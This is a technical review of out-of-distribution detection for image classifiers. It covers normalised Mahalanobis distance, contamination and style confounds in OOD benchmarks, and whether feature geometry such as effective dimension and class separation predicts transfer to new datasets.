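### Short features that pass as familiar

In SwinV2-B, pictures with short feature vectors tended to have small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were in-distribution. To test the effect of length, Müller and Hein scaled the features of every NINCO picture by the same factor and left the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector accepted none of the NINCO pictures when their features were doubled in length and all of them when the features were halved. It also accepted a vector of zeros, which a detector based on the feature norm would reject before any other.

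The number of dimensions helps explain this. Over the training data, the squared distance from a picture to its own class mean always averages the number of features, which is 1,024 in SwinV2-B. This total is the sum of modest deviations in many directions. A vector of zeros has no such scatter, and its distance depends only on how far the origin is from the nearest class mean. That distance can therefore be ordinary even if no familiar picture has features near the zero vector.

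Müller and Hein also found that NINCO images often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, in networks with and without extra pre-training. Synthetic images, such as noise, mostly had shorter ones. The assumption that unfamiliar images have short feature vectors therefore often fails for natural photographs. It mostly holds for synthetic images, but the plain Mahalanobis distance can fail to detect those.

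### Removing the length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. It works on a network that is already trained, whereas Haas and colleagues rescaled features during training.

An example with two classes shows why it can help. One class's features point roughly along the first axis and the other's along the second. Their angles vary around the axis with a standard deviation of 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees, and their lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 19. The class means are then close to (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each class has a variance of about 27 along its own axis, because the lengths vary so much, and only about 1.3 across it. The shared covariance averages the two classes, so its variance is about 14 in both directions, which describes neither class well.

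An unfamiliar picture has features (3, 3), which point 45 degrees away from both classes. No familiar picture comes close to that direction. But the squared distance from the nearest class mean is about 4.1, below the limit of about 5.3 that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, so the detector accepts the picture. Tripling the vector to (9, 9) raises the squared distance to 5.9, and the detector rejects it, although the direction hasn't changed.

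After rescaling, the class means are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shared variance is about 0.005 in both directions. The unfamiliar vector becomes (0.71, 0.71). Its squared distance is about 117, far above the new limit of about 7.7, so the detector rejects it.

The gains in real networks are smaller but widespread. The table gives average FPR95 over the five OOD datasets:

| Network | Plain | Normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
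|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% | 37.9% | 32.7% | 40.2% | 41.1% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% | 54.3% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% | 67.8% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% | 63.7% | 47.0% | 72.0% |
| **Average of all 44** | **42.5%** | **34.9%** | **41.8%** | **38.9%** | **48.9%** | **41.9%** |

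Normalising improved the plain distance in 41 of the 44 networks, and the normalised distance was the best detector tested in 30 of them. On NINCO, normalising lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. The largest improvement was in a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, where the plain distance had been almost useless. On that network, three detectors that prune or clip unusual activations, or use nearest neighbours to adjust the energy score, still did slightly better than the normalised distance.

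Normalisation also made the assumptions more accurate. The typical mismatch between class variances and the shared variance fell from 51% to 35% in SwinV2-B. The familiar pictures that the detector wrongly rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634 before normalisation. Rejecting 5% of pictures at random would affect roughly 900 classes, so the errors were still concentrated in some classes.

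Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests on synthetic images, such as noise and pictures of a single colour. These images would be easy for people to reject, but they tend to produce short feature vectors. A detector failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images as in-distribution. The plain distance failed 5 tests with ConvNeXtV2, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT trained on images and captions. The normalised distance passed all 17 with each model.

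Müller and Hein found that normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1% across eight networks on CIFAR-100. On Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's networks trained on small images, the normalised distance beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons for VGG-13s and 61% for ViTs, but it rarely ranked among the best detectors. On ImageNet, it was the best of their 22 scores in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the plain distance was best in 6%.

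### Where normalisation does harm

Two of the three networks that normalisation did not help in Müller and Hein's main results were augreg networks. It raised the average FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% in the ViT-B and from 21.0% to 23.9% in a larger ViT. Feature lengths in these networks already varied little and had no visible relation to the Mahalanobis score, so there was no distortion to remove. This could have been detected using only the familiar data.

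The other exception was the ordinary ResNet-50, and its average hides two opposite effects:

| OOD datasets | Plain | Normalised | Relative | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 75.5% | 65.4% | 64.6% | 84.1% |
| Far | 32.2% | 43.0% | 61.2% | 32.4% |

In this network, no single version of the distance was best for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Normalising improved detection of near-OOD inputs but worsened detection of far-OOD ones, and the relative distance had larger effects in both directions. This may be because far-OOD inputs have a large component outside the subspace that contains the class means. The relative distance cancels much of that component, while ViM measures a closely related one and did as well as the plain distance on far-OOD inputs.

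### Predicting which networks suit the distance

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, examined how pre-training and fine-tuning affect the score. Their results for EVA02, a transformer that first learns from unlabelled pictures, show how much the best version of the distance can depend on the recipe. These are average FPR95 figures over the same five OOD datasets:

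| Training of EVA02 | Plain | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| Then ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Then ImageNet-21K | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| Then ImageNet-21K and ImageNet | 40.8% | 40.3% |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet-21K gave the worst result for the plain distance and the best for the relative distance. The network without fine-tuning also used smaller images, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but this doesn't affect the other three rows. The relative distance did worse than the plain distance in DINOv2, which also learned without labels, with an FPR95 of 41.4% compared with 33.8%.

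Janiak and colleagues also examined which directions made detection possible. Some networks came close to their best performance with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of them. A ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K did best when the detector relied mainly on the directions in which familiar features varied least. However, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that keeping only the main directions of the training features in their convolutional networks improved the plain distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. Discarding low-variance directions can therefore remove noise in one network and the most useful evidence in another.

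To predict which networks suit the Mahalanobis distance, Janiak and colleagues combined two measurements of familiar data. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many directions the features vary in within a small neighbourhood. If the features lie along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a flat surface, the number quadruples. If r_1 to r_k are the distances to a picture's k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

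m = −1 / (average of log(r_j / r_k))

They used 50 neighbours and averaged m over the dataset.

The other measurement, the within-class spectral slope s, describes how quickly variance falls from one direction to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances along the main directions of Σ_W, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 means that each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before it. In a network with 768 features, the Mahalanobis formula would then give the last direction about 2,100 times as much weight as the first. With a slope of −0.005, the ratio would be about 46.

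Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to have a lower FPR95. Janiak and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.85, apparently calculated with the slope's negative sign kept. This is a per-model result, but it concerns detector performance, not how accurately the network classifies images after a shift. They chose the product after comparing many geometric measures, so a firm test would need networks that weren't used to choose it.

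Their explanation is that features with fewer local directions need more compact classes. This doesn't fully account for the result, because at a given dimensionality a lower product means a flatter slope, which they elsewhere associate with more diffuse classes. The extreme weights that a steep slope produces may be a better explanation, though such weights can also help, as they did in the ViT that relied on its low-variance directions.

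### An adjustable correction

Janiak and colleagues then turned normalisation into a setting that can differ between networks. They divide each feature vector by a power of its length:

new h = h / ‖h‖^β

The direction stays the same and the length becomes ‖h‖^(1 − β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and β = 1 gives Müller and Hein's normalisation. Two vectors of lengths 4 and 16 show what other values do:

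| β | New lengths |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8 and 64 |
| 0 | 4 and 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 4 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.06 |

Negative values exaggerate differences in length, values between 0 and 1 reduce them, and values above 1 reverse their order. The value that gave the lowest FPR95 varied widely across networks and OOD datasets.

To choose β without unfamiliar pictures, Janiak and colleagues compute m|s| for values of β from −2 to 2. The curve usually rises to a peak and then falls, though in some networks it falls and then rises. They choose the β inside the range whose m|s| differs most from the average of the values at the two ends. In most networks this choice maximises m|s|, even though lower values went with better detection across networks. They acknowledge that a relation between networks need not identify the best setting within one, but the rule still doesn't follow from the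 finding that inspired it.

They also argue that the score should be stable on familiar pictures, and they use the dimensionality and the shape of the variance curve to predict how this stability changes with β. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values, calculated separately for each network, had a median of only 0.54 and an interquartile range of 0.67.

Janiak and colleagues report that the selection rule improved only slightly on ordinary normalisation, which sets β to 1. Across all 21 networks in their full results, the plain distance had an average FPR95 of 40.4%, which fell to 37.6% with ordinary normalisation and 37.2% with the selection rule. For the relative distance, the figures were 38.3%, 37.5% and 37.3%. On a selection of 12 networks, the rule lowered the normalised distance's FPR95 from 59.0% to 57.8% on near-OOD datasets and from 20.6% to 20.2% on far-OOD ones.

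For the plain distance, the selection rule did better than full normalisation (β = 1) in 13 of the 21 networks, equally well in two and worse in six. It helped most where full normalisation was a poor choice. In a ViT with augreg training, the FPR95 was 35.7% without normalisation, 38.7% with full normalisation and 35.8% with the selected β. But in a large EVA02 network, the selected β gave an FPR95 of 40.2%, compared with 37.0% without normalisation and 37.8% with full normalisation. All the networks had ImageNet as the familiar data, and each had to use one β for every kind of unfamiliar input.

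### One correction or many?

Rescaling features to length 1 improved the Mahalanobis distance in 41 of Müller and Hein's 44 networks. This correction has no settings to tune, so it does not need to be adapted to each network using unfamiliar pictures. Choosing a separate β for each network lowered the average error by less than one further percentage point, so most of the benefit comes from the single correction. However, rescaling discards the features' lengths, which are part of the geometry. The corrected distance measures direction, scaled by how much the directions of familiar features vary.

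Detection performance still varies widely between networks after normalisation. In Müller and Hein's results, the FPR95 of the normalised distance ranged from 17.7% to 52.5%. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowered it from 40.1% to 26.7% for SwinV2-B and from 44.6% to 24.3% for ConvNeXt-B. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with the test objects, since ImageNet-21K covers many things that ImageNet's thousand classes leave out.

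Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated the effect of the training recipe by comparing 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They tested 21 detectors, including the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances, nearest neighbours and ViM, but not the normalised distance. No detector was best for every recipe. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Above that, it fell very slightly (rank correlation −0.08).

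Many of the most accurate networks were trained on blended images or images with pieces of others pasted in. Krumpl and colleagues found that such training compresses the features and makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Detectors based on geometry or feature statistics held up comparatively well, while the performance of those that depend on the network's outputs or on particular activation patterns dropped more. This supports using geometry when the training recipe is unknown, but it doesn't show which geometric score to use.

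A detector's rank among its rivals is also a poor guide to how many unfamiliar pictures it will catch. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks, using 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to belong to none of its classes. A normalised Mahalanobis distance, plain or relative, was the best detector on six of the eight networks. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from the relative version on DINOv3-7B, a network with about seven billion parameters.

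## How much of the evidence depends on the choice of test data?

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on one network, EVA02-L, and picked the best detector for each test set. The lowest FPR95 on their own test set was 3.8 times as high as the lowest on NINCO. The network and the detectors were the same, so the difference comes from the pictures. Some test sets are harder than others, and several popular ones also contain errors that distort comparisons between detectors.

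### How a benchmark is built

A detection benchmark uses held-out pictures from the classifier's own dataset as the ID test set and pictures of other things, usually from other datasets, as the OOD test sets. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 validation pictures as the ID test set. Their near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 pictures from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K. Their far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (mostly plants), Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. They also set aside 5,000 ID and 1,763 OOD pictures for choosing a detector's settings, so nobody has to tune on the test data.

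This design assumes that the OOD pictures contain no objects from the ID classes and differ from the ID pictures in content, not just in source or style. If a method also trains on auxiliary OOD pictures, those must not resemble the test pictures too closely. In the first version of OpenOOD, some auxiliary classes also appeared in the test sets. Zhang and colleagues admit that this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

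### Familiar objects in the OOD sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet. Leaving out unclear cases, they counted the pictures that contained an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes:

| OOD dataset | Pictures with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
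| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole test class overlaps with an ImageNet class, as with the hayfields in Places, since "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases only particular pictures overlap, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

A detector is right to accept the zebra, but the benchmark counts this as a mistake. On SSB-hard, a detector that accepted 95% of the pictures with familiar objects and rejected all the others would have an FPR95 of about 40%.

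Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose half the pictures in an OOD set contain familiar objects. A strong network accepts 90% of these and 20% of the truly unfamiliar pictures, so its measured error is 55%. A weak network misses many of the familiar objects and accepts 40% of both kinds, so its measured error is 40%. The weak network looks better although it makes twice as many real mistakes. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of this kind, an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A ViT recognised the pole and a ResNet-50 did not, and the benchmark penalised the ViT.

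Removing the contaminated pictures from the Species sample lowered a ViT's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance, the geometric score. Contamination had therefore hidden part of its advantage over softmax confidence.

### A set checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO by hand because filtering the pictures automatically would already require a reliable out-of-distribution detector. They chose 64 classes and inspected every picture, with a ViT's five most likely ImageNet classes displayed to remind them what to check for. They excluded Sumatran orangutans, since ImageNet's "orangutan" label could cover them, and dropped any picture they were unsure about, which left 5,879.

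Both detectors and networks ranked differently on NINCO than on the older datasets. For one pre-trained ViT, ViM had been the best detector, but Mahalanobis distance was best on NINCO, and relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. With softmax confidence, ViTs pre-trained with CLIP had done best on the older datasets, but a ConvNeXt did better on NINCO. Cleaning may not explain all of these changes, because NINCO also contains different classes.

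The choice of classes matters a lot even when the pictures are clean. With Mahalanobis distance, the same ViT had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over NINCO's classes, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals and 84% of the donuts as in-distribution. The fur seals can be recognised, since a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of them correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that will appear when a classifier is in use, so an average over 64 classes describes only those classes. The most useful features also vary with the test data. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the feature directions that worked best for detecting one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

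ImageNet's own test pictures have the opposite problem, because some of them are unfamiliar. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked 2,597 validation pictures to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned no class. They found that 655 were unfamiliar and 962 contained familiar objects, and they could not settle the other 980. The 655 pictures make up 1.3% of the validation set. FPR95 allows a detector to reject 5% of that set, so correctly rejecting all 655 would use up about a quarter of the allowance. These pictures are also unusually hard, because ImageNet's original labellers mistook each of them for a familiar class. More than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed, so the high error rates on them don't represent unfamiliar pictures in general.

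### New classes or new styles?

OOD pictures from another source may differ from the training pictures in cropping, lighting or style, and a detector could respond to those differences instead of to the new objects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove these differences by taking all their OOD pictures from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet. They excluded broader and narrower versions of ImageNet's classes, all living things (whose categories overlap in confusing ways), and classes that people can't easily tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins. The dataset has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes. Their final review took six hours, less than a second per picture, so it was much less thorough than the checks behind NINCO.

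They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. These are some of the average AUROCs:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.760 | 0.593 |

ASH-B, which prunes the network's activations, beat softmax confidence by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but was slightly worse than it on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's advantage disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beat softmax confidence by 0.01 or more. The largest logit made a small gain because it ranked misclassified ImageNet pictures as more familiar, but it was no better than softmax confidence at detecting the new classes.

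The two distances did badly on both datasets partly because of the networks tested. All 13 were convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, and the Mahalanobis distance was the plain version. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same pattern on NINCO in a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, where Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.758 and softmax confidence had 0.815. In the pre-trained ViT, Mahalanobis distance did better than confidence, with 0.950 against 0.872.

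Yang and colleagues also tested whether detectors respond to style. They compared artistic renditions of familiar classes with photographs of new classes, using a separate network to match the two groups by their distance from ImageNet's images. ViM, the energy score and ReAct, which clips large activations, all flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes. Another test measured how well detectors accepted the renditions while rejecting the new classes. Every AUROC was below 0.5, with 0.480 for softmax confidence, 0.378 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.359 for ViM. This means that each detector usually rated a rendition of a familiar class as less familiar than a photograph of a new class.

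Flagging the paintings could still be useful if the classifier tends to mislabel them. But when Yang and colleagues counted every misclassified picture as one to reject, softmax confidence did best in all their comparisons.

Their most striking check used five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has not learned from any data, so a detector using it should do no better or worse than guessing. The AUROC was close to 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors consistently scored blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some benchmark results could therefore reflect simple image properties unrelated to what the network has learned.

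### A shortcut in the training data

Auxiliary OOD pictures can create a similar problem. Abrahao trained CIFAR-100 networks with different auxiliary pictures and measured the AUROC of softmax confidence on the two standard near-OOD sets:

| Auxiliary pictures | Tested on TinyImageNet | Tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.809 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet-597 | 0.999 | 0.774 |
| Places365 | 0.952 | 0.751 |

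TinyImageNet-597 shares no classes with the TinyImageNet test set, but both come from ImageNet. Replacing TinyImageNet-597 with Places365, which does not come from ImageNet, lowered the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.952. Places365 also differs in showing scenes instead of objects, so the shared source may not explain the whole drop.

The CIFAR-10 results are more revealing because neither set of auxiliary pictures helped. The networks may have learned mainly to recognise pictures from other sources, which would help on TinyImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, since CIFAR-10 comes from the same source as CIFAR-100. Abrahao's version of PFS also trained on TinyImageNet pictures, so its good softmax results on CIFAR-100 may have benefited in the same way. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the table lists identical AUROCs for two methods on both test sets but different averages.

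### Which comparisons hold up?

OpenOOD's test sets were still the usual choice in 2026. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *AOE* (2026) both use SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and *AOE* also trains on TinyImageNet-597. Some researchers test more widely. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds OpenMIBOOD (a set of medical benchmarks) and ICONIC-444 (whose tasks include classifying almonds and wheat). *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) adds corrupted pictures and artistic renditions of familiar classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

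Müller and Hein averaged their results over the same five ImageNet sets. At the contamination rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, a detector that accepted 95% of the pictures with familiar objects and none of the others would have an average FPR95 of about 14%. The best of the 44 networks scored 17.7%, so many of its apparent errors may have been correct decisions. The same network and detector still made real errors, accepting 18.6% of NINCO's clean pictures.

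A gain of a point or two on such an average is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another. This includes the 0.4 points Janiak and colleagues gained by choosing a separate β for each network. Rankings can also change easily when the leading detectors have similar scores.

Large differences between networks, such as the range from 17.7% to 52.5% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance, are much harder to attribute to the choice of test data, because all 44 networks were tested on the same images. The benefit of normalising was also larger on clean data, at 10.9 percentage points on NINCO alone compared with an average of 7.6 points over the five sets.

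### What a score means in use

Even an accurate benchmark score can mislead readers about how a detector will perform in use. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, roughly one flag in ten is correct at an FPR95 of 40%. At 17.7%, the best FPR95 among the 44 networks, the detector flags 82 OOD inputs and 495 in-distribution ones, so still only about one flag in seven is correct.

The proportion depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are:

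| OOD inputs in 10,000 | OOD inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 82 | 495 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 823 | 450 | 65% |

A better FPR95 would barely help in the middle case. Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would flag 495 familiar inputs along with all 100 OOD inputs, so only one flag in six would be right. Reducing the false alarms requires a more lenient threshold. Accepting 99.5% of familiar inputs would cut the false alarms to about 50, but the detector would also miss more OOD inputs, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many.

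The false-alarm rate also stays at 5% only if the familiar inputs don't change. If a new camera made 15% of familiar pictures fall on the wrong side of the threshold, the detector would raise 1,485 false alarms instead of 495. If it still caught 82 OOD inputs, about one flag in 19 would be correct. Zhang and colleagues tested for this problem by adding corrupted and restyled pictures of familiar classes to the ID test set, which posed a significant challenge for every detector they tried.

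## Can geometry measured on familiar data forecast accuracy under shift?

A detector can reject unfamiliar inputs, but it can't predict which of several networks would classify them best. If the geometry of familiar data could predict this, people could choose a network before knowing what conditions it would face. The evidence is fairly encouraging when the new data contain new classes, but much weaker when the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes.

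### Similar accuracy, different transfer

Chou and colleagues trained networks from five architecture families on CIFAR-10. For each pairing of architecture and optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network classified over 99% of the training pictures correctly, and test accuracy ranged from 88% to 95%. They then measured how well linear probes could learn the classes of CIFAR-100 or of ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size.

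ID accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with probe accuracy, as did simple statistics such as the share of active features. Several measures of how widely each class spreads through the feature space did much better. One is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a class varies in:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The λs are the variances along the main directions of the class. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6, because one direction has most of the variance.

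Effective dimension and effective utility were also strong predictors across architectures, optimisers and both new datasets. Networks with higher values transferred better. NC1 and the numerical rank of the features were less consistent, though rank failed in only a few settings, such as VGG-19 trained with one of the optimisers.

### Dimension, radius and utility

The participation ratio gives every picture in a class equal weight, but the pictures closest to other classes have the most effect on where a linear boundary can go. Chou and colleagues therefore use the GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) framework, which gives those pictures more weight.

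GLUE measures how easily a linear boundary can separate the classes. Suppose we project the features onto a randomly chosen subspace with fewer dimensions. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which a boundary still separates the classes at least half the time, so a lower value means the classes are easier to separate. It depends on three properties of the features:

N_crit = P × D_eff / (Ψ_eff × (1 + 1/R_eff²))

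P is the number of classes. The effective dimension D_eff measures how many directions the relevant within-class variation covers, and the effective radius R_eff measures the size of that variation relative to the class centres. The effective utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate.

For two classes with a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, N_crit is 11.1. Halving the dimension lowers N_crit to 5.6. A lower dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate, yet it was associated with worse transfer.

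Chou and colleagues suggest that low-dimensional networks rely on too few features, perhaps including shortcuts such as recognising cows by the grass around them. They didn't identify the features, so this is a hypothesis. They also point out that untrained networks have very high dimension and generalise poorly, so their finding applies only to trained networks with comparable ID accuracy.

### Two sets of weights for each architecture

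The PyTorch software library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures. The newer set, v2, has higher ImageNet accuracy than v1. Chou and colleagues used dimension and utility to predict which set would transfer better to nine datasets, including pets, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made a prediction only when both measures favoured the same set by more than the estimated error.

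This is a better test than the one Janiak and colleagues used for their predictor of detection performance, because the measures were chosen on different networks from those tested. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), compared with a reported 37% for choosing by in-distribution accuracy.

The paper's text mentions 15 architectures, which would make 135 comparisons, but its results list only 14. At nine comparisons each, those 14 make 126, and the 73% is correct for them. The 37% appears to be 67 out of 180 comparisons, which would cover all 20 architectures in the study, including those for which geometry gave no prediction.

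A fairer comparison uses the same 14 architectures and adds the simple rule of always choosing v1. Choosing by ID accuracy means always choosing v2.

| Architectures | Geometry | Always v1 | Always v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 58 of 72 | 58 | 14 |
| MobileNetV3 and ResNet-152 | 14 of 18 | 14 | 4 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 8 of 9 | 1 | 8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7 of 9 | 7 | 2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 4 of 9 | 4 | 5 |
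| ViT-H/14 | 1 of 9 | 1 | 7 |
| **Total** | **92 of 126** | **85** | **40** |

Always choosing v1 would have been right 67% of the time. Selecting by geometry gave a different answer only for WideResNet-50-2, where it favoured v2. This raised the success rate, but the improvement comes from a single architecture. The 126 comparisons are also far from independent, since more than half involve RegNets, a closely related family of convolutional networks.

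Counting wins doesn't show how much the choice between v1 and v2 can matter. For one small RegNet, v1 was 0.5 percentage points worse than v2 on pets but 17.4 points better on aircraft.

The forecast fails most clearly for ViT-H/14. Its v1 weights had higher dimension (9.89 against 8.32) and utility (0.946 against 0.907), but v2 transferred better to seven datasets and tied on another. On iNaturalist, v2 reached 69.8% and v1 59.6%. For the ViTs, v1 keeps the pre-trained features fixed and trains only a final layer on ImageNet, whereas v2 adjusts the whole network. Adjusting the whole network compressed the features but made them more useful for most of the new tasks.

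Predictions from other measures of compression, including NC1, rank and the participation ratio, were right 62% to 76% of the time, whether the measures were used alone or in pairs. Some did slightly better than dimension and utility, so the ImageNet results don't favour GLUE in particular. The choice of weights mattered less when Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the new task. Networks that started from v1 sometimes learned faster, but both versions ended with similar accuracy.

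### The training recipe as a common cause

A training recipe can change both the geometry of a network and how well it transfers. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

separation = 1 − (average cosine distance within classes / average cosine distance overall)

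where cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. Ordinary softmax training gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 77.0%, and the least separation, 0.349, but its features transferred best. Across the losses, separation had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average probe accuracy.

They also took one of the losses and varied only its temperature. The logits in this loss are cosines divided by the temperature, so at a higher temperature the network has to separate the classes more to reach the same confidence.

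| Temperature | Separation | ImageNet | Cars | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.06 | 0.693 | 77.5% | 33.3% | 72.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

As the temperature rose from 0.04, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed while transfer to cars and flowers kept getting worse. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated networks, because only the temperature setting changed. It still doesn't prove that separation itself made transfer worse, since the temperature could affect the features in other ways.

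Performance suffered much less on the pets dataset, and Kornblith and colleagues found that 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. This probably explains why Chou and colleagues' geometric predictions were right for only four of the 14 architectures on pets.

The v2 recipes can include label smoothing, which trains a network to give every class a little probability. In the ResNet-50s, label smoothing raised separation from 0.349 to 0.420 and lowered probe accuracy on cars from 60.3% to 54.8%. Geometry may therefore work as a predictor partly because it reflects the kind of recipe used to train a network.

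### Compression across layers

Related research compares layers instead of networks. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached linear probes to every layer of networks trained on small images. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the first seven layers were enough to reach 95% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compressed the features.

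They measured this compression with the numerical rank, the number of directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. If the variances are 1,000, 100, 2 and 0.5, the rank is 3. In the tunnel, the rank fell to roughly the number of classes. Probe accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 classes fell along with the rank, and was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel.

The tunnel effect depends heavily on the training data. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. They calculated how much accuracy each network retained by dividing probe accuracy at the penultimate layer by that at the best layer, so a network with 40% at the penultimate layer and 50% at the best retains 80%. Averaged over eight new datasets, 39 networks retained less than 80%, while four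 retained at least 95% and so had practically no tunnel.

Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised average retention from 64% to 78%. Retention also rose with more classes and higher resolution, but fell with greater depth. Removing two early pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps, raised retention from 65% to 84% in a pair of VGG-style networks. Every network trained on CIFAR had a tunnel, but most of the eight widely used ImageNet networks that Harun and colleagues tested did not.

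Excessive compression is especially common in networks like those in Chou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, so a measure that detects it may be less informative about networks trained on larger and more varied data. In later work on neural collapse, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan found a trade-off between layers, but the same trade-off may not hold between finished networks.

### Corrupted pictures of familiar classes

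Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with noise, fog, altered contrast and other corruptions. ID accuracy was the best predictor in these tests, although not for every corruption, and the link with compression did not hold.

Chou and colleagues trained their networks to similar ID accuracy, which may partly explain why ID accuracy predicted transfer to new classes so poorly. It can't be the full explanation, because the remaining differences in ID accuracy were enough to predict accuracy on corrupted pictures.

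The contrast makes sense because the tasks require different information. A network that learns to tell dogs from trucks can ignore fur length. It may still recognise a blurred dog, but a probe trained on its features will struggle to distinguish breeds. Kornblith and colleagues likewise found that the choice of loss affected accuracy on shifted pictures of the original classes much less than it affected transfer.

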